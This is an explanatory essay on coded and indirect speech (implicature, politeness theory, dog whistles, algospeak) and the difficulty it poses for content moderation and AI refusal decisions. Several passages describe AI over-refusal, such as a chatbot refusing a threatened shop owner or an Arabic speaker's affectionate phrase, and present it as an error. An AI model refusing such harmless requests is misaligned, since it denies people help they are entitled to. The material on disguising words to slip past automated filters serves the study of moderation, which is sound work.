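# Coded and Culturally Indirect Speech in Content Moderation and AI Refusals

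## Coded speech, indirect speech and the decisions they complicate

People who use coded or indirect speech mean something other than the literal sense of their words. This causes difficulty for anyone who has to judge those words from a distance, which now includes the staff and software that moderate social networks and the AI models that decide whether to carry out a request. Suppose a shop owner writes on her neighbourhood's Facebook page that she has told the police who is demanding money from the businesses on her street. A man she has never met replies, "Lovely shop. Those old wooden buildings burn so fast."

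Taken literally, the message is a compliment and a remark about timber. The owner reads it as a threat to set fire to her shop. To read it that way, she has to know that people who extort money punish those who talk to the police, that the man has no ordinary reason to mention fire, and perhaps that another shop on the street burned down in the spring. None of this is in the nine words. If her brother had written them after a year of telling her to buy smoke alarms, she would read them as more nagging about fire safety.

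Linguists use the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words. The stranger's comment is a veiled threat, which only implies the violence, so a reader needs the context to recognise it. The comment also gives him plausible deniability. Because the literal words were harmless, he can disown the threat and tell the police that he was admiring the building.

### Who hides what from whom

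Coded language is wording that a speaker deliberately chooses so that its literal meaning differs from its intended one, which an informed reader has to decode. Indirect speech is much more ordinary. The hearer infers the meaning from context and convention, and the speaker need not be hiding anything. When a host tells her guests that it is getting late, they all know she wants them to leave. Several related terms get confused with these two, and it helps to ask whether the speaker hides the meaning on purpose and, if so, from whom.

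| Term | What it is | Example | Does the speaker hide the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect speech | Speech whose meaning the hearer infers from context and convention | "It's getting late," to guests | Not usually |
| Euphemism | A softer expression for something unpleasant or taboo | "passed away" | No, it only cushions it |
| Idiom | A set phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words | "spill the beans" | No, though learners of the language may miss it |
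| Hyperbole | Exaggeration that the speaker expects nobody to take literally | "I'll kill him if he's late again" | No |
| Coded language | Wording that an informed reader must decode | "the parcel," for a drug delivery | Yes, from anyone without the key |
| Dog whistle | An expression that sounds ordinary to most people and has a second message for a particular group | "international bankers," when antisemites mean Jews | Yes, from the general public |
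| Algospeak | Altered words, euphemisms or emojis that help a user avoid real or imagined automated moderation | "unalive," for "kill" or "die" | Yes, from software |

Dog whistles and algospeak are both coded language, but they have nearly opposite audiences. A politician's dog whistle is meant for a few listeners in a large crowd. Algospeak is meant for the whole crowd. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) point out in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that it is meant to exclude machines, whereas older codes excluded other people. Replacing a filter with a human reviewer should therefore help a good deal with algospeak. It will help much less with a dog whistle if the reviewer is one of the people the speaker didn't want to understand it.

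These labels describe how words are used, so the same words can fall under different ones. "I'll kill him" is hyperbole from a tired colleague and a threat from someone else. "Unalive" spread as a way to avoid filters, but some people now say it in conversation as a plain euphemism.

Coded speech is not necessarily harmful. Russian satirists under the tsars wrote in fables to get past the censor, and gay men in Britain used a slang called Polari among themselves. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) classify coded wording by how a writer hides a meaning and a reader recovers it, such as through respelling, emojis or nicknames, and deliberately leave out why the writer does it. That makes sense for a detection tool, but a moderator who finds the code still has to work out its purpose, because someone might write "unalive" to mourn a friend or to goad a stranger.

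Some speech baffles outsiders although nobody has disguised it. A nurse who says that a patient "coded" means that his heart stopped. A Nigerian who promises to "flash" a friend is going to ring once and hang up, so that the friend sees the missed call. Such jargon and dialect are plain speech to the people who use them. Fillies and colleagues classify language by how far a writer has altered the wording and how many participants can still understand it. They call language opaque when it is little altered but few understand it. They reserve "coded language" for heavily altered wording that few can follow, which is narrower than the usual sense, and treat algospeak as heavily altered wording that most people can follow. An outsider can easily mistake opaque language for coded language because both look strange.

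### What happens to a post

The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Content Moderation Simulation* defines content moderation as checking what users post against a platform's policies, by human review, automated tools or both. The result may be deletion, a temporary suspension or a ban. Large platforms check posts in several stages, and the comment about wooden buildings could be missed at any of them.

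Moderation starts with written rules. Platforms publish some for users and keep longer, non-public guidance for staff, according to Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques*, a teaching text from around 2020. The definitions vary. In *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, who wrote a glossary for an industry group, argue that a search engine, a game and a dating service each need their own definitions, and note that there is no international consensus on the legal meaning of terms such as "hate speech". For coded speech, a rule also has to specify what moderators should do when the words themselves are innocent. Meta (2023), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported that it had finalised text for its public rulebook on "ambiguous or implicit language", which moderators can identify as a violation only with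 additional context.

Software usually checks the post next. The simplest kind is a blocklist, which responds to a forbidden word by warning the user, rejecting the post or quietly flagging it for human review. A more capable kind is a classifier, a program that learns from past moderation decisions to predict whether a new post breaks a rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. The document also acknowledges that the technology is very good at catching near-copies of known bad posts but struggles with nuances of wording. A veiled threat written for one shop owner has no earlier copies to match, and "burn" next to "wooden buildings" looks like a remark about houses.

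A user report is the first chance for somebody who knows the background to speak up, and here the owner does. Northeastern University lists several weaknesses of user reports: somebody has to see the harmful post first, people disagree about what is unacceptable, and malicious users report people they dislike. A person may not read the report either, because Meta lets its technology settle a report alone when it can analyse the content.

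If the comment goes to a human reviewer, it joins a queue that Meta orders by how severe the harm could be, how quickly people are sharing the post and how likely it is to break a rule. A nine-word reply with few shares and no suspicious vocabulary will probably rank low on sharing and on likelihood of a violation. It may also rank low on severity, because its wording conceals how severe the harm could be. The reviewer needs to see the post it replies to in order to understand it. A wrong decision can also affect later ones, because Meta uses reviewers' decisions to train its software.

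An appeal is a request for a second review, typically from the person whose post or account the platform has removed. Reports differ on who reviews appeals at Meta. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*, Meta says that human experts will stay in charge of the most complex decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that wrongly banned users can often appeal only to more AI. Both could be true if "in charge" means supervising the system rather than reading each appeal.

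Escalation passes a case from ordinary reviewers to specialists who may use more context. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, explains in *UK DRILL MUSIC* (2022) that Meta's internal specialist teams make decisions "at escalation" and that only those teams may apply certain policies. If a policy on implied meaning is one of these, an ordinary reviewer could understand a threat but have no power to remove it.

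Platforms are relying less on human moderators. Facebook had about 15,000 of them in 2020, by Northeastern University's figure. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would transform its enforcement over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) added that Meta was testing tools based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. By June AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reported in November that TikTok was also shifting moderation from people to AI. Some Meta staff told the *Guardian* that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, according to Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*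 (2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems make fewer mistakes than people do. Platforms are increasingly moderating posts with the same kind of software that chatbots use to answer questions.

### When the request goes to an AI model

A refusal occurs when an AI system declines a request. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a short, friendly comment about a neighbour's shop that mentions how fast old wooden buildings burn. As in moderation, the difficulty is telling whether the comment is a veiled threat, but here the model is being asked to write the comment rather than review it.

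The model is talking with one person and can ask what he means. Asking "What's the comment for?" takes a few seconds, but a moderator with a long queue cannot practically ask the author of every doubtful post. The person may lie, so asking helps most with people who had nothing to hide and just phrased something oddly. The model otherwise has less to go on than a moderator. It often has no thread or history between the two people to read, and the shop owner is not there to report anything.

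The model would also write the words itself, so drafting a threat would mean helping to make it, whereas a platform that leaves a threat up has failed to stop someone else's act. That is a reason for caution, but the model rarely has to choose between writing the full message and refusing. It can, for example, offer a note about smoke alarms that leaves out the menace.

The shop owner might paste the stranger's comment into the same chatbot and ask whether she should be worried. Her message would contain the same nine words. Refusing to answer because of them would be an over-refusal (the refusal of a harmless request), and it would deny help to the person the caution was meant to protect. In an ordinary chat, she would probably have no reviewer to appeal to and could either rephrase her question or give up.

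Moderating requests in several languages adds a further difficulty, because a model can be consistent about wording without being consistent about meaning. Speakers of Levantine Arabic say *to'oborni*, literally "may you bury me", to people they adore, expressing a wish to die before the loved one does. A model has same-wording consistency if it gives the same decision to a request and to its literal translation. Same-meaning consistency requires the same decision for requests with the same intended meaning and risk, however each culture phrases them. A model that treats "may you bury me" as talk of suicide in both Arabic and English has the first kind of consistency but not the second. It would refuse an Arabic-speaking grandmother who wanted the phrase in a birthday verse, but would write a verse for an English grandmother who wanted to say she loves her grandson "to bits".

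### Two kinds of error, and how to count them

Moderation can fail through under-enforcement, which leaves up content that breaks the rules, such as the stranger's comment, or over-enforcement, which removes content that doesn't, such as the brother's. The equivalent errors for an AI model are helping with a harmful request and over-refusal. Meta describes the same problem with its own software, which will remove millions of innocent posts if it is too aggressive and miss altered copies of bad ones if it is not aggressive enough. Coded speech makes this worse. The stranger and the brother wrote identical words, so a filter that checks only the words will get one of the two cases wrong, however it is adjusted.

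Researchers score detection systems with three numbers. For example, if four of ten comments are threats, a filter might flag five comments and be right about three of them.

- Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are threats: 3/5, or 0.60.
- Recall is the share of real threats that the filter flags: 3/4, or 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower figure: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

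With a lower threshold for flagging, the filter picks out eight comments, including all four threats. Precision drops to 4/8, or 0.50, recall rises to 1.00, and F1 is again about 0.67. The filter no longer misses a threat, but it now flags four harmless comments instead of two. A reader cannot tell from F1 alone which kind of error a system makes. Many papers report macro-F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for threats and harmless comments, which has the same limitation.

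Precision also depends on how rare threats are. Four in ten is far more than a normal comment section would contain. In its original setting, the filter caught three out of four threats and wrongly flagged one in three harmless comments. At the same rates, in 1,000 comments with only four threats, it would flag three threats and 332 harmless comments, for a precision below 1%. Test collections often contain a much higher share of the posts a filter is meant to catch than a live feed does. Firoozfar and colleagues, for instance, used a list of likely terms to raise the share of coded posts in their sample. This is a sensible way to get enough examples, but a filter's precision will usually be higher on such a sample than on a live feed.

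## How linguists and philosophers explain unstated meaning

The stranger's comment about wooden buildings doesn't state a threat, but the shop owner infers one, and she would be unwise not to. Linguists and philosophers explain in several ways how hearers make such inferences and why speakers rely on them. They disagree about where the unstated meaning comes from, and so about what a moderator would need to know to judge a post fairly.

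### How a hearer works out an implicature

Most later work starts from lectures that the British philosopher Paul Grice gave at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treats conversation as a joint effort in which people normally say what the purpose of the talk requires at that point. He called this the Cooperative Principle, and put four groups of more specific rules, or maxims, under it:

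- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

People often break these maxims. A liar breaks one and hopes nobody notices. A speaker can also break one so openly that the hearer is bound to notice, which Grice called flouting. The hearer then assumes the speaker is still cooperating in some way and looks for a meaning that would explain the remark.

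His first example is a conversation about a mutual friend who works in a bank. One person asks how the friend is getting on. The other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener can reason as follows:

1. Literally, the speaker has said that the friend has not so far been to prison. That is true of most bank employees, and nobody asked.
2. The remark therefore looks irrelevant. But the speaker seems to be taking part in the conversation as usual.
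3. It would be relevant if the speaker thought the friend was potentially dishonest, since the friend now works around other people's money.
4. The speaker knows that the listener can work this out, and has done nothing to prevent it.
5. So the speaker has conveyed that the friend is potentially dishonest.

Nobody goes through these steps consciously. Grice required only that a hearer could replace the intuition with an argument of this kind. The argument may have more than one possible conclusion. Perhaps the friend is honest but has treacherous colleagues who might get him into trouble. Grice thought that when the list of possible explanations is open-ended, the implicature is indeterminate, so two sensible listeners could understand the speaker differently.

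Grice lists five things the listener relies on: the usual meaning of the words and whom they refer to, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both people have all of this and know they share it. A moderator who sees only the nine words about the shop has the first two, while the owner has all five, which is a good reason to take her report seriously even when the words look harmless.

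Speakers can rely on background knowledge that only some listeners share, so that the others miss the meaning. Grice imagined two adults talking in front of a child, with one speaking obscurely enough that the child won't understand but the other adult will. The second adult may also gather that the child shouldn't hear about the matter. Coded language works the same way, with a moderator or the general public in place of the child.

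A speaker can often cancel an implicature by adding a clause, such as "and I don't mean he's a crook, it's just that they arrested the last two clerks". This matters for moderation because it makes plausible deniability possible, although cancelling an implicature while speaking is different from denying it later. The stranger who tells the police that he was admiring the building is making a claim about what he meant last week, and they don't have to believe him.

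The other feature is that an implicature usually survives rewording, because the hearer infers it from the content. "Timber shops go up quickly, don't they?" would frighten the owner just as much, so a blocklist of phrases will not help here. The exceptions are implicatures of Manner, which the hearer infers from odd wording. A reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to a song's score implies that the performance was dreadful, which "sang" would not imply.

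The stranger's threat is cooperative in the sense that he wants the owner to understand him, and that is enough for her to start reasoning about why he mentioned fire. Calling a threat cooperative may still seem strange, and Grice himself found that quarrels fit badly with the idea of conversation as a kind of contract.

### Politeness as a reason to be indirect

Grice's account explains how a hearer recovers an unstated meaning, but does little to explain why a speaker would leave it unstated. The most influential answer is politeness. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, described striking parallels in how speakers of different languages, chiefly English, Tamil and the Mayan language Tzeltal, build polite sentences. They traced the parallels to "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the public self-image a person wants others to respect. They divided it into positive face,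 the wish for other people's approval, and negative face, the wish to act without interference.

Many ordinary acts threaten face. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, and a request threatens negative face because it puts pressure on the hearer to do something. Somebody who wants to borrow a car has five options, from the least cautious to the most:

- ask outright ("Lend me your car")
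- ask while showing warmth ("You're a star, lend me your car?")
- ask while showing reluctance to impose ("I'm sorry to ask, but could I possibly borrow your car?")
- hint ("There are no buses tomorrow")
- say nothing

The heavier the threat, the more cautious the option. Brown and Levinson gave the weight as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act is in that culture. Suppose each runs from 1 to 5, and borrowing a car has an R of 4. If a woman asks her sister, the weight is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. If she asks her new head of department, whom she has met twice, the weight is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. She can be blunt with her sister, but will probably apologise to her boss or hint at the request by mentioning the buses. These numbers are invented because the theory has no units, and only their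 order matters.

Adding the factors together also hides the difference between a small favour from a stranger and a large favour from a relative. Asking a stranger in the street for the time might come to 4 + 1 + 1, which is also 6, but people word that request differently from a request to borrow a sister's car. In *We're Not In A Club Now*, Grainger makes the related criticism that the formula reduces context to a few background variables that settle the politeness strategy in advance, which leaves context little role in creating meaning.

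The better-known objection is that this idea of face is Western. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that Japanese speakers care less about freedom from interference than about acknowledging their place in a group. On meeting somebody, a Japanese speaker may say *yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, roughly a request that the other person treat her well. This would count as an imposition under the theory, but Japanese hearers find it courteous. In *Offers and expressions of thanks as face enhancing acts*, Koutlaki makes a similar case for Persian from recorded conversations and interviews. She describes Persian face as pride (*šæxsiæt*) combined with honour (*ehteram*), and treats the offers and thanks of *tæ'arof*, Iranian ritual politeness, as ways of raising face.

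Defenders reply, first, that Brown and Levinson never claimed that cultures agree on the details. They allowed the size of an imposition (R) to vary, and wrote that a society with a norm of sincerity would find honest disapproval less threatening. This is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any result will fit if researchers can set R for each culture after seeing how people talk.

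The second reply is that critics confuse two meanings of "politeness". Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, argues that part of the debate would go away if scholars separated the everyday sense from the theoretical construct. This distinction helps with disputes over whether some phrase "counts" as polite in Japanese, but it does little to answer Koutlaki's evidence. The formula measures only how far an act threatens face, so it has no term for what a host does when he presses food on a guest to honour him.

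### Requests in different languages

The theory also implies that a hint is more polite than an openly worded request, which researchers could test. In the 1980s, Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper led a large comparison called the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project. Participants read short descriptions of everyday situations, each followed by a dialogue with a gap, and filled in what they would say. In one situation, a student wants a flatmate to clean up the kitchen, and in another, a police officer wants a driver to move a car.

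The researchers coded each request on a nine-step scale and grouped the steps into three levels. "Clean up the kitchen" is direct. "Could you clean up the kitchen?" is conventionally indirect, because it is literally a question about ability but everybody recognises it as a request. "You've left the kitchen in a real mess" is a hint.

Blum-Kulka and House compared five groups in the project's 1989 book. Speakers of Argentinian Spanish were the most direct, followed by Hebrew speakers, with speakers of Canadian French and German in the middle and Australian English speakers the least direct. About four in ten Argentinian requests were direct, compared with one in ten Australian requests, but conventional indirectness was still the most common choice in all five groups. *Politeness and in-directness across cultures* (2009) used the same kind of task with English, German, Polish and Russian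 speakers. It also found strong agreement on conventional indirectness in the scenario it tested, despite earlier claims that Polish and Russian speakers make little use of questions as requests. Both studies relied on written questionnaires, and people's answers may be tidier than their everyday speech.

In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987), Blum-Kulka asked Hebrew and English speakers to rate requests separately for indirectness and politeness. Hints were rated the most indirect, averaging 7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English. Conventionally indirect requests, such as those starting with "could you", scored only 3.0 and 2.7, because hardly anyone takes them literally in context. But both groups rated these requests the most polite. She argues that a hint imposes on the hearer by making them figure out what the speaker means, while "could you" lets the speaker look indirect and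 takes the hearer almost no effort to understand.

Small changes in wording can also settle the meaning. In another of Blum-Kulka's experiments, people read sentences without context. About half judged "can you open the window" ambiguous between a question and a request, but everyone took it as a request when "please" was added. A hint has no such marker, so a reader without the context has little evidence of what it means.

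The two groups did differ over hints, which Israelis rated less polite than Americans did. Blum-Kulka connects this with the high value that Hebrew speakers place on *dugri*, or straight, talk, which they associate with sincerity and solidarity. She leaves open whether cultures simply weigh clarity against face differently or whether some clarity is part of politeness everywhere, which can't be determined from two languages alone.

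In a 1992 study, the American psychologist Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-Nam Yang asked participants from the US and South Korea to word requests in situations that varied in distance, power and imposition. Both groups became more polite as these increased, as Brown and Levinson had proposed, but the Koreans adjusted more to power and distance. So there is decent support for the three factors, though their weights differ between groups.

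In 1997 Holtgraves published a questionnaire that separately measures how much people speak indirectly and how much they look for indirect meanings in what others say. Koreans scored higher than Americans on both. The second habit is more relevant to moderation, because someone who looks for hidden meanings will catch more real hints and presumably also find some that nobody intended. Two reviewers from different countries could disagree about a post even if both read it carefully. Still, these are average differences in what people report about themselves, so a platform can't use them to predict how a particular reviewer will read a comment.

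### High-context and low-context cultures

Training courses often simplify such findings into a distinction that the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall popularised in *Beyond Culture* (1976). In high-context communication, most of the information lies in the setting or in what the people already know, while in low-context communication most of it is in the words. Hall put Japan towards the high end and Germany, German-speaking Switzerland and Scandinavia towards the low end.

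The definition is useful, but the ranking of countries rests on weak evidence. In 2008, Peter Cardon reviewed 224 publications on business and technical communication and found that writers relied heavily on Hall's model, although almost nobody had validated it. Hall had not explained how he measured or ranked the cultures. In 2011, Markus Kittler and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about the country classifications that later researchers use. William Gudykunst and colleagues found in 1996 that people's individual values, and how they saw themselves in relation to others, predicted their communication style better than their national culture did.

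The request studies also fit Hall's ranking poorly. Writers who extend the ranking usually place Latin America towards the high-context end, yet the Argentinians made the most direct requests of the five groups. The Germans, a standard example of a low-context people, were considerably less direct. A defender of Hall could answer that bluntness is not the same as low context, since close friends can give each other orders because the friendship makes clear that no offence is meant. That may well be right, but it would mean that how directly people speak doesn't show where their country belongs in the ranking, as a good deal of practical advice assumes it does.

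Hall illustrated the idea by contrasting twins who grew up together, and need few words, with two lawyers in a courtroom, who have to spell things out. Both pairs could live in the same town, which suggests the idea is better applied to how well people know each other than to their nationality. For a moderator, it probably matters more whether a comment comes from a group of old friends or a public thread between strangers than whether its author is Japanese or German.

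### When deniability pays

Grice and politeness theory both assume that speaker and hearer are broadly on the same side. In *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), Pinker, Nowak and Lee start from cases where speaker and hearer may be at odds, such as bribes, threats and sexual advances. In one example, a police officer stops a driver for running a red light. The driver wants to offer a bribe but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. If he says nothing, he gets a ticket. If he openly offers money, a corrupt officer lets him go and an honest one arrests him. If he says "So maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here", a corrupt officer takes the hint. An honest officer probably understands the hint too, but can't prove attempted bribery in court and just writes the ticket.

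The driver's expected cost depends on the share of officers who are honest, *q*, and on what the bribe, the ticket and the arrest would cost him. Pinker and colleagues call these costs *c₀*, *c₁* and *c₂*, and the expected costs are:

- silence: *c₁*
- open bribe: *q c₂* + (1 − *q*) *c₀*
- veiled bribe: *q c₁* + (1 − *q*) *c₀*

Suppose the bribe is $50, the ticket is $200 and an arrest costs the driver the equivalent of $5,000.

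| Share of honest officers | Silence | Open bribe | Veiled bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | $50 | $50 |
| 2% | $200 | $149 | $53 |
| 50% | $200 | $2,525 | $125 |
| 100% | $200 | $5,000 | $200 |

If the driver can't hint at a bribe, he should offer one openly only if *q* is below (*c₁* − *c₀*)/(*c₂* − *c₀*), which is about 3% here. If he can hint, he does best to do so whenever some officers are corrupt and others are honest. He gains nothing by hinting if he is certain that every officer is corrupt, and he may as well keep quiet if every officer is honest.

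This result depends on corrupt officers acting on vaguer remarks than honest officers do. Pinker and colleagues show that hinting is never the best choice if both kinds of officer respond to hints in the same way, with a probability that rises in proportion to how direct the remark is. The average outcome of a half-direct remark is then halfway between those of silence and an open bribe. Deniability works when a remark is direct enough for a corrupt officer to act on but too vague for an honest one.

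Honest officers have a higher threshold because innocent drivers also say things like "can we sort this out here?", and a false arrest does serious harm. That higher threshold also protects guilty drivers. The stranger at the shop is protected in the same way by all the people who really are just chatting about timber. A platform could narrow the range by removing comments on weaker evidence, but some of those people would then lose their comments too. There is a case for doing this to some extent, because losing a comment is much less serious than being arrested, so a moderator shouldn't need a criminal court's standard of proof. The case is weaker when the penalty is a permanent ban.

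People also hint when they face no legal penalty. A diner without a reservation may tell the head waiter "I was wondering if you might have a cancellation" while holding a banknote. Pinker and colleagues explain that the head waiter normally has authority over the tables, and an open bribe would turn that relationship into a trade. If he refused an open bribe, both of them would be embarrassed. The risk of embarrassment discourages the diner from offering one openly, as the risk of arrest would if the bribe were illegal.

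People also hint when the hint fools nobody. When Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines, both know what he was asking. But Sally might think that Harry believes she missed the point, and Harry might think that Sally believes he missed the refusal. They lack common knowledge, in which each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. An open proposition would create it, and they could no longer act as if they were just friends. Pinker and colleagues conclude that deniability in such cases need only be possible, and doesn't have to be plausible.

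They also suggest that people speak as if to an imagined audience. A hint depends on tone and on what came before, so its meaning becomes less certain when someone repeats it, whereas a plain statement keeps its meaning. Online, the audience is real and includes moderators. A threat can be clear to its target but debatable to everyone else who sees a screenshot of it.

The 2008 paper offers these ideas mainly as predictions. *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, by Lee and Pinker, followed it with experiments in which participants judged the intentions and reactions of characters who made risky requests more or less directly. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015) found that people associate indirect wording with less public accountability, and that such wording makes a wrongful act seem more permissible. A veiled threat may therefore serve partly to reassure the person who makes it. These findings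 rest on judgements about imagined scenes, so they are better evidence of how people understand hints than of what real officers or extortionists do.

### Three accounts of dog whistles

While the driver wants to be understood by one listener whose sympathies he doesn't know, a dog whistle is meant for a crowd whose sympathies differ. Most readers would take the post "The cosmopolitan elite has sold out towns like ours" as a complaint about rich people who feel no attachment to such towns. But in the late 1940s the Soviet press attacked Jewish writers and critics as "rootless cosmopolitans", and some antisemites still use "cosmopolitan" to mean Jews. When the US senator Josh Hawley criticised a "cosmopolitan elite" in a 2019 speech, some listeners heard that second meaning, and Hawley rejected the charge.

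The philosopher Jennifer Saul, in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018), sorts dog whistles by whether the target audience recognises the message and whether the speaker intends the effect. With an overt dog whistle, insiders know that the speaker is addressing them. With a covert one, even the target audience doesn't notice the message, because the word stirs attitudes they would be reluctant to act on openly.

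The evidence for covert effects comes largely from American racial politics. Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley reported in 2005 that white Americans' racial attitudes predicted their support for spending on prisons much more strongly when the question referred to "violent inner city criminals" than when it referred to "violent criminals". Tali Mendelberg studied a 1988 campaign advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who committed violent crimes while on leave. Her research suggested that the ad's racial effect faded once people publicly called it racist.

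On Saul's account, the sentence about the cosmopolitan elite could be any of several acts. An antisemite may write it for readers who know the code (overt and intentional). A campaign consultant may choose it because it makes voters uneasy about Jews without their realising why (covert and intentional). A shopkeeper may repeat it from a speech, with no idea of its history, and still have the same effect on voters (covert and unintentional). The words are identical in all three cases, so a moderator can't tell from them which act took place. The platform also has to decide whether its rule concerns intent or effect, because the shopkeeper is innocent under a rule about intent but possibly not under one about effect.

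A covert dog whistle doesn't fit Grice's account either. In an implicature, the speaker must expect the hearer to be able to work out what is meant, but the consultant's plan would fail if voters worked it out.

Justin Khoo offers a simpler explanation in *Code Words in Political Discourse* (2017). He argues that a code word doesn't need a second meaning. It works because hearers already believe something that lets them draw the conclusion themselves. A reader who thinks that the cosmopolitan elite is mostly Jewish takes the post to be about Jews, while a reader without that belief takes it to be about wealthy bankers who live in several countries. This explains deniability, since the writer never expressed the antisemitic part. It also means that a moderator can learn very little from the post's wording and needs to know what its likely readers believe. The same post could be fairly harmless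 in a sociology group and very harmful in a forum full of conspiracy theorists.

The exact word seems to matter, which is a problem for Khoo's account. If hearers reason only from what the post is about, "the worldly, well-travelled elite" should prompt the same inference as "the cosmopolitan elite", and it doesn't appear to. Robert Henderson and Elin McCready press this objection. Khoo could reply that the relevant belief is about the word, for example that people who complain about "cosmopolitans" generally mean Jews. That seems a reasonable repair, but it brings Khoo's account close to Henderson and McCready's.

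In *How Dogwhistles Work* and a later book, *Signaling without Saying* (2024), Henderson and McCready treat a dog whistle as a signal of what kind of person is speaking, much as an accent can be. Listeners who know how antisemites talk will think a speaker who says "cosmopolitan" is more likely to be an antisemite, while other listeners notice nothing. Speakers choose their words by weighing what kind of person each part of the audience will take them to be and how it will react. Some dog whistles only identify the speaker as an ally. With others, listeners who recognise the speaker as an ally also reinterpret the message, and in this example they would read "elite" as "Jews".

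On this account, the wording is evidence about the writer, and its strength depends on who else uses the word. In an invented example, 2% of the people who complain about elites on a local news page are antisemites, and the word "cosmopolitan" appears in 10% of their complaints but only 0.5% of other people's. The chance that a complaint with the word comes from an antisemite is (0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.005), or about 29%. Although antisemites use the word twenty times as often, a moderator who removed every such post would be wrong about the writer roughly seven times in ten. On a forum where half the members are antisemites, the same calculation gives 95%. A difference this large between settings is a strong reason to let moderators see where a post appeared and what else its author has written.

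The accounts also differ over what happens when somebody points out the code. If the Willie Horton research is a good guide, explaining a covert dog whistle can weaken it, so a note about the word's history might do more than deletion. A note about an overt dog whistle would have little effect on insiders who already know the word. On Henderson and McCready's view, it would teach the rest of the audience what the word signals, which makes the word riskier to use and gives the speaker a reason to find a new one.

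## Field studies of how and why people speak in code

Most examples linguists and philosophers use are invented or come from famous speeches. Other researchers collect what ordinary users post, ask them why they wrote it, or track a word from one website to another. They have found many ways of speaking in code besides the dog whistle, and motives that range from sparing a landlord's feelings to celebrating mass murder.

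### Eleven ways to encode a meaning

Firoozfar and colleagues sort coded wording into eleven mechanisms. They drew their first categories from existing lists and linguistic theory, tried them on 300 posts, and added new ones for items that didn't fit. They stopped when they needed no new top-level category for another 300 posts. The eleven mechanisms are easier to remember in five groups, based on what a reader needs to know to recover the meaning.

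| What the writer does | Mechanisms | Example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the form of a word | Orthographic transformation, phonetic substitution, formal compression, morpho-lexical encoding | "not see" for "Nazi" | Ordinary knowledge of the language, and perhaps reading it aloud |
| Applies a rule | Formal encoding systems | "161" for "AFA" (Anti-Fascist Action) | The rule, which here replaces each letter with its place in the alphabet |
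| Gives a thing another name | Conventional sign reassignment, referential alias encoding | "420" for cannabis | Having learned the name from other users |
| Hints at the meaning | Semantic circumlocution, metaphorical and metonymic encoding | "snow" for cocaine | General knowledge and the context |
| Switches to other signs | Pictorial and symbolic encoding, cross-linguistic transformation | "muerte" for "death" | The other language, or what people use the picture to mean |

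The first group covers respelling ("dr\*g"), soundalikes, abbreviations ("DV" for domestic violence) and new words made from old ones ("covidiot"). Firoozfar and colleagues labelled 2,000 posts and found soundalikes in 331, more than any other mechanism. Just ten posts switched to another language or script, but the researchers had collected only English posts.

About 15% of the 1,737 coded expressions combined more than one mechanism. For example, "161" abbreviates a name and replaces the resulting letters with numbers.

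A reviewer who speaks English can usually work out the first group unaided, and software can reverse a rule once somebody has identified it. Renaming is harder because the word looks normal, and even a moderator who knows the code may not know which meaning the writer intended. "Accountant" means a sex worker in some TikTok posts but almost always has its ordinary meaning elsewhere. "Keep yourself safe" is a kind wish, but some users write it because its abbreviation, KYS, also stands for "kill yourself".

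### Writing around a filter that nobody can see

Much of the evidence about motives for algospeak comes from interviews with 19 TikTok creators in the summer of 2022. The interviewers searched the app for 70 known algospeak terms, messaged 198 people who had used them, and spoke to those who agreed. The creators were 19 to 32 years old, mostly white and mostly American, and each had at least 14,000 followers.

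The creators generally wanted to discuss subjects that TikTok's rules allowed, such as sex education, race or gay life, but believed its software would remove their videos anyway. One creator posted an educational video about sexual assault with the word "harassment" written out, and TikTok removed it as harassment. A similar video with the word disguised stayed up. Another creator had a diagram of a vulva removed but saw explicit material elsewhere on the app. Several thought that TikTok suppressed videos by Black or gay creators in particular.

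None of the creators interviewed could see how TikTok reached its decisions, so they worked by trial and error or copied other people. Their theories of how moderation worked differed, and one creator who spoke openly about abortion was surprised to find others disguising the word. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what creators believed and felt, but much weaker evidence of what TikTok's software did. They also can't show how common algospeak is, because the interviewers chose people who used it.

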